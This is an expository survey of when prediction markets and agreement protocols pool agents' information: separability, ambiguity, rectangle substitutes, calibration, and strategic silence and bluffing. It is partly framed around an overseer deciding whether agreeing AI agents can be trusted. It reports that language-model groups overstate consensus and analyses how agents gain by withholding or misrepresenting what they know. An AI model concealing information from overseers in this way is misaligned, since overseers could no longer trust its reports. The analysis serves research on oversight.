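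For weighted threshold functions, Feigenbaum and colleagues also bounded how long the market takes. In each round, a trader bids one of two values, depending on its bit, so the price gives one linear equation in the bits. Each price that reveals something new removes at least one dimension from the set of remaining possibilities, so the market finishes in at most n rounds.

Some questions need at least half that many rounds. Suppose two binary numbers have n digits each, each of 2n traders holds one digit, and the question is whether adding the numbers produces a carry out of the top digit. Feigenbaum and colleagues constructed a prior for which the first price reveals something only about the top digits. If exactly one of those is a 1, the traders face the same problem again with numbers one digit shorter, so in the worst case they need n rounds. The guarantee holds even when the relevant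 facts emerge one after another, provided that the traders keep trading.

### Who knows what

Whether a question is separable depends on both the question and how the information is divided. An example is the question of whether exactly two of three bits are 1.

Suppose first that each trader sees one bit. The question is not a weighted threshold function, because the answer changes from no to yes and back to no as the number of 1s rises. The construction above gives this prior:

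- probability 1/6 for each of the three states with exactly two 1s
- probability 1/3 for the state with three 1s
- probability 1/6 for the state with none

A trader holding a 1 puts a total probability of 1/3 on the states where the answer is yes and 1/3 on the state where it is no. A trader holding a 0 puts 1/6 on each answer. So everyone forecasts 1/2 and nobody learns anything.

Honest traders can also get stuck when the bits are fair and independent, a prior that may look less contrived. The first trader forecasts 1/2 if its bit is 1 and 1/4 if it is 0, so its forecast reveals the bit. If the bit is 0, the others only have to find out whether their two bits are both 1, which is an AND, and the market succeeds. If the bit is 1, they have to find out whether exactly one of their two bits is 1, which is an XOR of fair bits, so the price stays at 1/2. The market therefore fails half the time,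 because an informative first trade can leave the traders with a prior from which they can make no further progress.

In another version, each trader sees the other two bits instead of its own. Galanis used this version as the hardest set-up in his experiment with language models, and he gives votes that pass the test. A trader votes −1 if it sees two 1s, −10 if it sees two 0s and +4 if it sees one of each.

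| Number of 1s | Votes of the three traders | Sum | Exactly two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | no |
| 2 | −1, +4, +4 | +7 | yes |
| 1 | −10, +4, +4 | −2 | no |
| 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | no |

The security is now separable, so rational traders will reach the right price from any prior. A trader can tell on its own whether exactly two bits are 1 only if it sees two 0s, but the traders' information now overlaps enough for the votes to work. Overlap doesn't always help this much. The parity of the three bits remains non-separable when each trader sees two of them, because if the bits are fair, the unseen third bit leaves both answers equally likely.

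Giving traders more information cannot make a separable security non-separable, since they could still cast the same votes as before. But an overseer who doesn't know what each agent has seen often can't tell whether a security is separable. The overseer can tell for Arrow–Debreu securities, which are separable however the information is divided.

### When traders are unsure of the odds

The theorem assumes that every trader has one precise prior. On an unfamiliar question, a trader may instead consider a range of probabilities reasonable. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies ambiguity-averse traders, who judge each trade by its expected payoff under the least favourable probability in their range.

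The main example has three states: Britain votes for Brexit, Britain votes against it, or the government cancels the referendum. A security pays 1 if Britain votes for Brexit and 0 otherwise. The first trader knows only whether the referendum was cancelled, and the second knows only whether the vote went against Brexit. Because the security pays in only one state, it is an Arrow–Debreu security, so with a precise prior the market is certain to price it correctly.

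Suppose instead that the traders consider any probability of Brexit from 0 to 1/3 reasonable, with the rest split equally between the other two states. The true state is Brexit and the market opens at 0. The first trader knows that the referendum took place, so it now puts the probability p of Brexit anywhere between 0 and 1/2. If it raised the price to y under the quadratic rule, it would expect to gain

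2py − y²

At p = 0 this is a loss of y², so the trader, judging by the worst case, does better to leave the price at 0. It would also have left the price at 0 if the vote had gone against Brexit or the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing. The second trader then leaves the price at 0 for the same reason. The price stays at 0, although the two signals together show that it should be 1.

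The failure would still happen if the upper limit of the probability range were barely above 0, but it depends on the opening price. With an opening price of 0.2, the first trader would leave the price there if the referendum had taken place, because 0.2 is within its range, but would lower it to 0 if the referendum had been cancelled. Leaving the price alone would therefore reveal that the vote took place, and the second trader could move the price to 1. Whoever sets the opening price can thus influence the result without knowing anything about the answer. In other examples, Galanis and colleagues show that the market can fail from several opening prices, and even when the traders consider every state possible.

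They define strong separability, a stricter version of separability. It replaces Ostrovsky's single prior, under which every trader expects the security to pay v, with a set of priors under which every ambiguity-averse trader would leave the price at v. A security is strongly separable if this can happen only when the security is certain to pay v.

Galanis and colleagues prove that strong separability is necessary and sufficient for aggregation with ambiguity-averse traders, whether or not the traders look ahead. When traders do look ahead, the proof requires a special notion of equilibrium, because an ambiguity-averse trader may make a plan and later not want to carry it out. Galanis and colleagues also give a shortcut for checking whether a security is strongly separable, but it leaves out the states in which the security pays exactly v. As a result, the shortcut classifies the Brexit security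 as strongly separable, although their definition excludes it.

With those states included, strong separability is very demanding for a yes-or-no question. Whenever public information leaves the answer open, there must be a possible state in which a single trader knows the answer is yes, and another in which a single trader knows it is no. A question whose answer is the AND of two traders' signals fails this condition, because neither trader can know alone that the answer is yes. The Brexit security has this form, since it pays only if the referendum took place and the vote did not go against Brexit. Under ambiguity aversion, the guarantee therefore excludes every question on which traders can reach a yes only by combining their signals.

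Securities with more than two possible payoffs can do better. Galanis and colleagues show how to build, for any division of information, a strongly separable security that pays a different amount in every state, so that its price eventually reveals everything the traders know. With two bits, for example, it could pay $2 if A's bit is 1 plus $1 if B's bit is 1. But the design has to fit the division of information. They prove that when there are at least three states, no security whose payoff varies across states is strongly separable for every division, so no security can replace Arrow–Debreu securities.

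### The laboratory test

Galanis and colleagues tested the theory on 288 people in Paris, who traded in pairs over twelve rounds. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an imaginary urn of 90 red, green and blue balls. One trader learned whether the ball was blue, and the other whether it was green. The pair then took turns forecasting the value of a security, which was either 0 or 100, and earned money under a quadratic market scoring rule.

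Some pairs traded a security that paid 100 only for a red ball. Like the Brexit security, of which it is another form, it is separable but not strongly separable. The others traded a strongly separable security that paid 100 for red or green. Some pairs knew there were 30 balls of each colour, while others knew only a range for each. For pairs trading the red-ball security, the ranges were 0 to 30 red balls and 20 to 70 of each other colour. The market opened at either 0 or 50. These three variations made eight groups of 36 people.

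The most important test is the separable security with an opening price of 0 and a red ball, because the theory predicts that ambiguity will stop the market from working there. The median distance between the final forecast and the true value was 30 points when people knew the numbers of balls and 50 when they knew only the ranges, a significant increase in error (p = 0.001). Not knowing the numbers made no significant difference for green and blue balls, or for the strongly separable security, where the p-values with an opening price of 0 were 0.107 for red, 0.133 for green and 0.195 for blue.

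This supports the prediction that ambiguity harms the separable security, but the sizes of the errors don't match the theory, which predicts an error of 0 when people know the numbers and 100 when they don't. The median errors were 30 and 50, so people were evidently making other mistakes as well. The evidence that ambiguity doesn't harm strongly separable securities is weaker, because a p-value of 0.107 doesn't rule out a real effect. The strongly separable security tested was also easy to price, since the trader who knew whether the ball was blue always knew what it would pay.

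The prediction about opening prices was not confirmed. Ambiguity-averse traders should have found the right price for the separable security after a red ball when the market opened at 50, but the median error when people knew only the ranges was still 50. The only sign that the opening price mattered was that errors after a blue ball were somewhat larger when the market opened at 50 than at 0 (p = 0.068). The correct price after a blue ball was 0, so the markets that opened at 0 had started at the right answer.

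## When does agreement guarantee accuracy?

Two agents who each hold one fair bit agree at once that the parity of the bits is equally likely to be odd or even, although pooling the bits would reveal the answer. Two agents who have read the same log also agree at once, but neither has anything to add. An overseer who sees only that the estimates match can't tell these cases apart. The cases differ in how much one agent's signal would help someone who already has the other's.

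### What a second signal is worth

We can measure a signal's value by how much it reduces the expected squared error of the best estimate. An estimate of 1/2 on a yes-or-no question with even odds has an expected squared error of 1/4. If both agents have read a log that settles the question, A's signal is worth 1/4 to someone who knows nothing and 0 to someone who already has B's. In the two-bit problem, A's bit is worth 0 alone and 1/4 to someone who has B's. Signals are substitutes when their value falls as other signals become known, and complements when it rises.

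The simplest version of the condition, called weak substitutes, compares only complete signals. Frongillo and colleagues show that this is too weak to make agreement reliable. In their example, both agents see the same coin flip, and each also sees a private bit. After heads the two bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. Asked how likely the bits are to differ, both agents say 10% after heads and 90% after tails. They agree exactly, although their two bits together would give the answer. A's signal reduces the error by 0.16 on its own (from 0.25 to 0.09) and by 0.09 when B's is already known (from 0.09 to 0), so weak substitutes holds. Most of the value comes from the coin, so comparing complete signals doesn't reveal that, once both agents have seen the coin, each bit is useless without the other.

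Weak substitutes also does little to help an outsider who sees several experts' estimates but doesn't know how their signals are related. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) reports Neyman and Roughgarden's result that, under weak substitutes, the outsider's best guarantee is no better than that from picking one expert at random.

### Rectangle substitutes

Frongillo and colleagues therefore require the value of signals to diminish at every stage of a conversation. At any point, what the agents have said narrows A's possible signals to some set S and B's to some set T. If A's signals are the rows of a table and B's are the columns, S and T define a rectangle.

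Let Y be the quantity to estimate. Given S and T, let y₀ be the best estimate without either agent's exact signal, y_A the best estimate with A's, y_B with B's, and y_AB with both. The signals satisfy rectangle substitutes if, for every S and T,

E[(Y − y_B)²] − E[(Y − y_AB)²] ≤ E[(Y − y₀)²] − E[(Y − y_A)²]

where the expectations also take S and T as given. The left-hand side is the value of A's signal to someone who has B's, and the right-hand side is its value to someone who has neither.

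The XOR of two fair bits fails this condition. Before either agent says anything, y₀, y_A and y_B are all 1/2. The left-hand side is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, and the right-hand side is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The example with the shared coin also fails. If S and T contain only the signals that include heads, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.

The theorem uses two averages, both taken over all the signals the agents might have received. Agents agree to within ε if a quarter of the mean squared difference between their estimates is at most ε. An agent is accurate to within ε if the mean squared distance between its estimate and the pooled estimate is at most ε. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under rectangle substitutes, agents who agree to within ε are accurate to within

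10 ε^(1/3)

This holds for any protocol that brings them to agreement. But agreement here is measured as an average, so one pair of matching estimates doesn't establish it.

### Why the theorem holds

Let d be the mean squared difference between the two estimates. Frongillo and colleagues show that one can divide the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals, none wider than 2/N, so that the estimates fall in different intervals with probability at most N√d. So if the estimates are usually close, they will usually fall in the same interval.

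Now imagine telling B which interval A's estimate is in. B's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is the sum of two parts:

- The first is the distance that would remain after B learned the interval. Rectangle substitutes limits this to the amount by which A's own estimate varies within the interval, which is at most 4/N².
- The second is the amount by which learning the interval would move B's estimate. B can already guess the interval nearly every time, so this is at most 2N√d.

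Choosing N close to d^(−1/6) makes the sum about 6d^(1/3). Since d is at most 4ε, this is less than 10ε^(1/3). The condition covers every rectangle, so the same argument applies at the end of any conversation.

The argument fails for XOR at the first part. A's estimate is 1/2 whichever bit it holds, so it doesn't vary within the interval. Yet learning A's bit would still move B's estimate from 1/2 to 0 or 1.

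### How close the agents must be

The bound is very loose. To guarantee a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, the agents must agree to within one billionth, which means their estimates typically differ by about 0.00006. For quantities between 0 and 1, a rational agent's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate can't exceed 1/4 anyway, so the theorem adds nothing until the typical difference between estimates falls below about 0.008.

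If the condition holds, the agents can do much better by exchanging estimates. Frongillo and colleagues show that if A rounds its estimate to the nearest tenth and sends it to B, B's mean squared error is at most 0.01. The same rounding completely hid A's bit in the market on two slightly biased bits, but under rectangle substitutes, a difference between A's signals that barely changes A's estimate can't matter much to B.

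The condition also makes it safer to stop a conversation early. Agents who agree to within ε will still agree to within 10ε^(1/3) at every later step, so they can't nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

Squared error isn't always a sensible measure of agreement, because it treats a 1% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten-billion chance as almost the same. Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on ratios of probabilities and under which those two estimates are far apart. The accuracy bound for this measure is on the order of ε^(1/3) (log 1/ε)^(2/3).

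### Signals that nearly qualify

Real signals will rarely satisfy an inequality on every possible rectangle. Frongillo and colleagues also consider signals that violate it by a limited amount. Divide the table of signals into rectangles in any way, and average both sides of the inequality over them. If the left-hand side never exceeds the right by more than δ, agents who agree to within ε are accurate to within

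10 ε^(1/3) + δ

For two fair bits, δ is 1/4, so the bound with exact agreement is 1/4, which is also the agents' actual error. In the shared-coin example, δ is 0.09, which is again the actual error.

If each bit is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, δ is still at least 0.2498. Perfect reasoners can solve this version, but the size of the violation shows how much agents could lose if they can't tell forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 apart.

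*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses the substitutes condition, together with the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues, to guarantee near-optimal results for a person who consults AI systems. The guarantee requires the person's information and the AI's to be substitutes for predicting what is good for the person, so it doesn't cover cases where each holds half of the answer.

### How this differs from separability

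Rectangle substitutes and separability restrict different things. Separability depends on what the security pays and who knows what, and must hold for every prior. Rectangle substitutes depends on the actual joint distribution of the signals and the answer. Neither implies the other, as these cases show:

| Signals and question | Value of A's signal alone | Value once B's is known | Rectangle substitutes? | Separable? |
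|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the same fair bit. Is it 1? | 1/4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Each sees a fair bit. Are both 1? | 1/16 | 1/8 | no | yes |
| Each sees a fair bit. Do they differ? | 0 | 1/4 | no | no |
| A's bit is fair and B's is always 0. Do they differ? | 1/4 | 1/4 | yes | no |

In the second row, the bits are complements, but a market on the question is certain to reach the right price eventually. In the last row, the question is an XOR, but everyone already knows B's bit, so A can answer alone. This is like asking whether a test passed when everyone knows that a flag of 1 means "passed".

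Ostrovsky's guarantee covers traders who look ahead, but it holds only in the limit of endless trading. The theorem of Frongillo and colleagues gives a numerical bound whenever the agents stop, but it assumes that they follow the protocol honestly. Frongillo and colleagues leave open which conditions would both make agreement accurate and give traders a reason to follow such a protocol.

### Independent evidence and false consensus

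Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) independently reached a related result in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. They use "false consensus" for agreement that leaves some of the agents' information unpooled, with XOR as their example. Their condition is that the agents' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, which is easier to recognise in practice than rectangle substitutes. Separate tests of the same patient would qualify if their errors were unrelated.

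Kong and Schoenebeck measure information in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to settle an even yes-or-no question. They define consensus as the point when no single agent's signal would add more than ε bits about the outcome to what everyone has already heard. If n agents reach consensus and their signals are independent given the outcome, all the signals together would add at most nε bits. For example, if each of ten signals would add at most 0.001 bits, all ten together would add at most 0.01. The bound can fail without this independence. If the outcome is whether two fair coin flips match, and each of two agents sees one flip, each signal alone would add 0 bits but the two together would add 1.

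The proof uses the fact that when signals are independent given the outcome, learning one cannot increase the expected information in another. Their joint value is therefore at most the sum of their separate values. This bound still holds after the agents talk, because the signals remain independent given the outcome and the conversation.

This bound is proportional to ε, which looks much better than a cube root, but it assumes a stronger kind of agreement. Two silent agents who have read the same log agree with each other, but they haven't reached consensus in Kong and Schoenebeck's sense, because each could still tell an outsider something. In a market that uses a logarithmic scoring rule, the expected profit from revealing a signal equals the information it adds, so this kind of consensus means that no trader can expect to earn more than ε.

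Whether signals are substitutes can depend on the measure. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is always positive in people who have it and positive 10% of the time in people who don't. Two such tests with independent errors are substitutes when measured in bits, because the first provides about 0.033 bits and the second adds about 0.028. They are complements when measured by squared error, because the first reduces the error by 0.0008 and the second by 0.0041. The second reduces it more because one positive result raises the probability of disease only to 9%, while two raise it to 50%. Agents who state their exact probabilities would still pool these results perfectly. Accurate agreement therefore doesn't require rectangle substitutes for squared error, though they are sufficient for it.

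### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

All of these results assume that agents share a correct prior and update on it perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a condition that one can check against a record of past forecasts. In its setting, two parties, such as a doctor and a predictive model, exchange messages about a new case each day before the outcome is revealed.

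A forecaster is calibrated if its forecasts match how often the event happens, so that the event happens on 70% of the days when it forecasts 70%. Conversation calibration requires this to hold separately for each forecast the other party might have just made. On days when B says 40% and A replies 70%, the event must happen 70% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of forecasts in each round. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior satisfies this automatically. Other forecasters can satisfy it approximately by running an efficient algorithm on top of an existing model.

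Over enough days, two parties who satisfy the condition will agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, as in Aaronson's theorem but without needing a prior. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's initial ones. But calibration doesn't guarantee that they pool their information. Two agents with fair parity bits who both say 1/2 every day agree and are perfectly calibrated, since the answer is yes on half the days, even though their bits together determine the answer.

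### The best function of both agents' information

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee of accuracy, but measures it against a different standard. The agents must do at least as well as the best function in a chosen class of functions that use both agents' information. This can be much easier than matching the pooled estimate.

The guarantee requires a weak-learning condition on three classes of functions: the joint class, a class that uses only A's information, and a class that uses only B's. If a function in the joint class beats the best constant forecast by γ in mean squared error, then a function in A's class or B's class must beat that constant forecast by at least w(γ), where w is a strictly increasing function. The condition must hold for every joint distribution of information and outcomes.

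The condition fails if the joint class contains XOR. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of two independent fair bits, one held by each agent. The XOR function then predicts the outcome without error, so its squared error is 1/4 lower than that of the constant prediction 1/2. No function of one bit does better than the constant. The condition can hold if the joint class contains only sums of a function of A's bit and a function of B's bit. But in this example the best such sum is the constant 1/2, so the agents meet the standard by predicting 1/2 and learn nothing about the outcome.

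Under the condition, if a joint function could do better than v across all the cases where the agents have settled on a forecast of v, one agent could also do better on those cases using only its own information. Collina and colleagues require each agent to have already made any such improvement, so no joint function can beat v by much. They also prove that the condition is necessary for this approach, because whenever it fails, there are cases where neither agent can improve on the shared forecast but a joint function can.

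Sums satisfy the condition when each agent's functions are bounded. If no function exceeds C in size, where C is at least 1/2, then

w(γ) = γ² / (16C²)

With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees that one agent alone can improve by at least 0.0006. For perfect reasoners, this implies that under any prior, their error after K rounds exceeds that of the best bounded linear function by at most an amount on the order of C/K^(1/6). Halving that bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The agents can also do better than the best such function. For the AND of two fair bits, the best sum has a mean squared error of 1/16, while perfect reasoners who exchange forecasts reach 0.

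### Complements that conversation can recover

Weak learning is a less demanding condition than substitutes, and some strongly complementary signals satisfy it. Collina and colleagues give an example in which A sees only noise, and B sees a useful measurement contaminated by the same noise. A's forecast alone is uninformative, so no formula for combining the two initial forecasts can do as well as subtracting A's noise from B's measurement, but A and B can do as well through conversation.

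In a version with whole numbers, an instrument displays the answer, 0 or 1, plus an offset from 0 to 9, and every combination of answer and offset is equally likely. A knows the offset and B knows the reading. The offset is worth nothing alone but 0.225 to someone who knows the reading, nearly as much as the 0.25 in the two-bit problem. The answer is the reading minus the offset, which is a sum of the required kind.

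B forecasts first. A reading of 0 or 10 would settle the question, so if B says 1/2, A can rule out both readings. If the offset is 0, the reading must then be 1, so A knows the answer is 1. If the offset is 9, the reading must be 9, so A knows the answer is 0. Otherwise A also says 1/2, which allows B to rule out offsets of 0 and 9. The agents keep ruling out values from both ends inwards and reach the answer by the tenth forecast.

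The two-bit problem is the same puzzle, except that the instrument returns to 0 after 1. It therefore has no highest or lowest reading from which the agents could start reasoning.

In the instrument example, the first two forecasts are both 1/2 four times out of five, so an overseer who stopped when the agents first agreed would usually stop too soon. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) distinguish such passing agreement from lasting agreement, where the agreed action never changes again. They construct problems that the agents could solve by exchanging ten well-chosen bits, but where they immediately agree on an action with an expected reward of only about 0.03 on a scale up to 1. Reaching lasting agreement can also take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations, even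 when a short exchange would have been enough.

Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that whenever the weak-learning condition holds, a short protocol can achieve any attainable level of reward, and its length doesn't grow with the number of possible observations. But a short protocol can exist even when exchanging estimates doesn't work. In the two-bit problem, the agents could send their bits instead of their estimates.

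### Agreement among language models

These results suggest that agents should exchange calibrated probabilities, not just their preferred answers. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested this with a chain of parities similar to Aaronson's. In one example, A holds the first and third of three fair bits and B holds the second. The probability of a yes is

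1/2 + 0.20 S₁ + 0.15 S₂ + 0.10 S₃

where each S is +1 or −1 and gives the parity of the first one, two or three bits. If the agents state exact probabilities, A's first message reveals S₁, B's reply reveals S₂, and A can then work out the full answer. If they say only which answer is more likely, B's term can never outweigh A's, so B repeats A's choice whatever its own bit. Their decision is then wrong, relative to the pooled information, a quarter of the time. Small neural networks trained on a five-round version behaved as the theory predicts.

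Shi and colleagues also gave language models different views of the same maze. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking them to name a move. Adjusting those probabilities with a calibration step learned from past conversations improved the results for all the models tested. Such a step can correct overconfidence or a tendency to defer to the previous speaker, as long as the reports still carry the information. It can't help with fair parity bits, where the correct report is always 1/2.

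Models may also agree more readily than their evidence warrants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated agent started with one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where participation could be matched, the rate of full consensus was 34 percentage points higher among models in chat mode than among people, and 44 points higher in reasoning mode. Consensus among the models did not track the group's accuracy. Everyone in the task gets the same puzzle, so these results are not evidence about how groups combine knowledge split among their members, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between language models as a sign that they are right.

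## Do agents with complementary knowledge have a reason to reveal it?

The theorems about agreement assume that agents state their true estimates at every turn. An agent that trades for profit might instead withhold its information until the others have traded. Complementary signals give it a reason to wait, because each signal is worth most to an agent that already knows the others.

### Who earns the profit

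In the earlier market on whether two bits differ, each bit is 1 with probability 0.51 and the price opens at 0.4998. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that revises the price honestly expects to earn the square of the change. If A trades first, it moves the price by about 0.01 and expects to earn 0.0001. B then infers A's bit, moves the price to 0 or 1, and expects to earn 0.2499. If the sponsor scaled the payments to total $1,000, A would get about 40 cents on average and B the rest.

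The answer depends equally on both bits, but the rule pays for changes in the forecast, and the forecast changes almost entirely when the second bit is revealed. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) compares such situations to bargaining. Traders who pool their information can win more from the sponsor than they could separately, and they may bluff to get a larger share.

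Larger groups divide the money even less evenly. If ten agents each hold such a bit and the question is the parity of all ten bits, the first nine to trade expect to earn 0.0001 in total and the last expects 0.2499. The first expects about 7 × 10⁻³², so almost any trading cost would keep it out of the market.

Agents with separate evidence about the same fact have the opposite incentive, and each would rather trade first. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and each of two agents has run an independent test that is right 90% of the time. The first to trade expects to earn 0.16, and the second only 0.035.

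### Silence and lies

In the two-bit market, suppose A trades first, then B, then A again. If A trades honestly on its first turn, B earns nearly all the profit. If A instead leaves the price unchanged, B's only trade reveals B's bit, and A earns 0.2499 on its second turn.

A could also lie by forecasting 0.49 instead of 0.51 when its bit is 0, at an expected cost of about 0.0003. If B believed this forecast, B would move the price all the way to the wrong answer, and A would earn 1 by moving it to the right one. Most of that would come from B, since the sponsor never pays more than about 0.25 in total.

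But B has no reason to trust A if it knows that A would gain by lying. In equilibrium, each agent knows the other's strategy, though not its signal. Let q be the probability that B gives to A's bit being 1 after A's first turn. B will then forecast q if its own bit is 0 and 1 − q if it is 1, so B expects to earn at least

0.2499 × (2q − 1)²

If A stays silent, q is 0.51 and B expects to win 0.0001. If A reveals its bit, q is 0 or 1 and B expects to win 0.2499. B's beliefs can't shift in a predictable direction, so anything A reveals makes q vary around 0.51, which increases the average of the square. The two agents can expect to win just under 0.25 between them, so A does best by staying silent, which leaves B as little as possible.

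Silence is also stable. Suppose that whenever A unexpectedly raises the price, B lowers q by 0.02 times the change, and whenever A unexpectedly lowers the price, B raises q by the same proportion. Even this small response makes every such move unprofitable for A.

If the bits are exactly fair, A has nothing to hide and nothing to gain by waiting, and the price never moves.

### When traders rush and when they delay

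*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a general account of when traders reveal their information early and when they wait. In its model, traders take a finite number of turns in a fixed order, and the market opens at the probability implied by their common prior.

Let V(A) be the expected score of the best forecast that someone could make from A, where A can be one signal or several. Let A′ be any version of A with some detail left out or random noise added, as long as it keeps whatever A has in common with B. The signals are strong substitutes if, for every such A, B and A′,

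V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

A and B are strong complements if the inequality is always reversed. They are strict substitutes or complements if the two sides differ whenever A′ is less informative than A and neither A nor B includes the other. The noisy versions matter because a trader can reveal only part of what it knows.

Chen and Waggoner prove two main results:

- If the signals are strict, strong substitutes, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals its signal before the next newcomer's first turn.
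- If the signals are strict, strong complements, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals nothing until all the traders who finish before it have taken their last turns.

When signals are substitutes, traders rush because a signal is worth more before the others have revealed theirs. A trader that plans to reveal its signal at a later turn would gain by revealing it now and never trading again. With complements, the trader gains by postponing, but only if the others trade honestly in the meantime. The second result therefore covers only perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which traders would respond in their own best interest even to moves they did not expect.

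Chen and Waggoner also prove converses. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone rushing. If signals are not strong complements, then for some order of trading, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone delaying.

Many real signals will combine substitutes and complements. In the earlier example where both agents see the same coin flip and each also has a private bit, the coin flip is a substitute and the private bits are complements. An agent would want to trade on the coin flip at once, before the other agent does, and keep its private bit to itself.

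The theorems also assume that any two different combinations of signals lead to different forecasts, so that traders can infer what the others know. This is a severe restriction. The two-bit problem violates it because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer, though the calculation above shows that A delays anyway. Even two equally reliable tests violate it, because when they disagree, the forecast is the same whichever one is positive. Chen and Waggoner believe the condition can probably be relaxed.

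Whether agents hurry can also depend on the scoring rule. The two tests discussed earlier, for a disease that affects 1% of people, are substitutes when measured in bits and complements when measured by squared error. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the first agent to trade expects to earn slightly more than the second. Under the quadratic rule, the first expects to earn only about a fifth as much as the second. An overseer who switched from the logarithmic rule to the quadratic rule would therefore give agents with the same evidence a reason to wait. With two fair bits, changing the rule can't give agents a reason to hurry, because neither bit alone changes the forecast.

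### Two kinds of independence

Earlier work reached similar conclusions for two kinds of signals. Chen and colleagues study the logarithmic rule, with a yes-or-no question and traders who know how the signals and the answer are related.

They first consider signals that are independent once the answer is fixed. For example, a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials, and each buyer knows only whether their own product broke in the first month. They prove that trading honestly at the first opportunity is then an equilibrium, and that it is the only one if every signal changes the trader's estimate and no two signals lead to the same estimate. In markets without a fixed end, it is the only equilibrium that reveals everything in finitely many trades.

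They also consider signals that are simply independent of one another, such as votes in an election where each trader knows their own vote, or the bits in the two-bit problem. Here the signals determine the answer, whereas in the earlier example the quality of the materials affected what each buyer saw. If each signal always affects the pooled estimate, and at least one trader has more than one turn, honest trading is not an equilibrium. The proof uses a lie like A's. If the other traders expect honesty, a trader can trade as if they had a different signal and later correct the resulting errors, gaining more on average from the correction than they lose by lying.

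The results on independent signals go back to Dimitrov and Sami (2008). According to Ostrovsky, they studied an infinite sequence of trades and found that no equilibrium is guaranteed to resolve all uncertainty after a finite number of trades.

This left open what traders with independent signals would do instead. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) answered the question for markets with a finite number of turns in an order that all traders know. In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, traders wait to reveal their information, as Chen and Waggoner's theorem for complements would later describe. When A trades first and third and B trades second, A's only equilibrium strategy on its first turn is to leave the price at the prior probability. If A sometimes chose one forecast and sometimes another, it could always do better by partly merging them, which would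 reveal less to B.

| Signals | Number of turns | Equilibrium behaviour | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the answer | finite | all traders reveal at once | Chen and colleagues |
| Independent of one another | finite, in a known order | all traders wait, but reveal everything by the close | Gao and colleagues |
| Independent of one another | endless | traders never reveal everything in finitely many trades | Dimitrov and Sami; Chen and colleagues |

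Gao and colleagues also suggest that if m traders could choose when to trade over n turns, none would reveal anything in the first n − m turns. Three agents with 100 turns available would not move the price during the first 97.

Their theorem requires that any two signals lead to different estimates, whatever one believes about another trader's signal. The two-bit problem doesn't meet this condition, because someone who thinks B's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 will forecast 1/2 whatever A's bit is. In the slightly biased market, this failure doesn't matter if A is silent, because B's forecast still reveals B's bit.

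Signals can also be dependent in both senses, as when agents have read overlapping sets of files. Gao and colleagues show that in a three-turn market where A has two possible signals, A must open any equilibrium by being honest, staying silent or using a particular mixture of truth and misdirection. They also give an example with an honest equilibrium, so dependence alone doesn't make agents wait.

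### How much a bluff can earn

In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues distinguish hiding information (reticence) from lying about it (bluffing). They work out an equilibrium with bluffing for a market on whether two bits are both 1, under the logarithmic rule. Agent A trades first and third, and agent B trades second. On its first turn, A can only trade honestly or as if its bit were 1.

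If the bits are fair, A bluffs one time in three when its bit is 0. It moves the price to 1/2 even though it knows the answer is no, and scores 1 bit less than if it had moved the price to 0. Half the time, B has a 1 and raises the price to 3/4, stopping short of 1 because A might be bluffing. A then lowers the price to 0 and gains 2 bits. If B has a 0, B lowers the price to 0 and A gains nothing more. The bluff breaks even on average, so A has no reason to bluff more or less often.

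A's expected total profit is 0.42 bits in this equilibrium, compared with 0.31 if it were always honest. It would be 0.50 bits if A could stay silent on its first turn and B knew that it would, so A bluffs only because it can't stay silent.

### What a known last round changes

These results may seem to conflict with Ostrovsky's theorem that the price of a separable security converges to its correct value in every equilibrium. Whether two bits are both 1 is a separable question, yet A has a reason to hide its bit.

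But the theorem holds only in the limit of an endless sequence of trades and gives no rate of convergence. Ostrovsky fits the endless sequence into a bounded period by making the intervals between trades shorter and shorter. Real agents need some minimum time to trade, so they get only finitely many turns before a deadline.

In an endless market, a trader who misleads someone always has a later turn on which to profit from it. Suppose that in some equilibrium the traders were certain to have revealed everything by turn 100. The trader at turn 99 could then mislead the trader at turn 100 and correct the price at turn 101. If everyone knows that trading stops at turn 100, that correction is impossible.

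A trader on its last turn has no future profits to protect, so it reports its true estimate. This holds in every equilibrium and for every kind of signal. If the others can infer each trader's signal from its last report, a market with a known last round reveals all the traders' information by the close. Until then, an overseer may learn almost nothing from the price. If she stopped the market early without warning, she could lose information that the traders were about to reveal.

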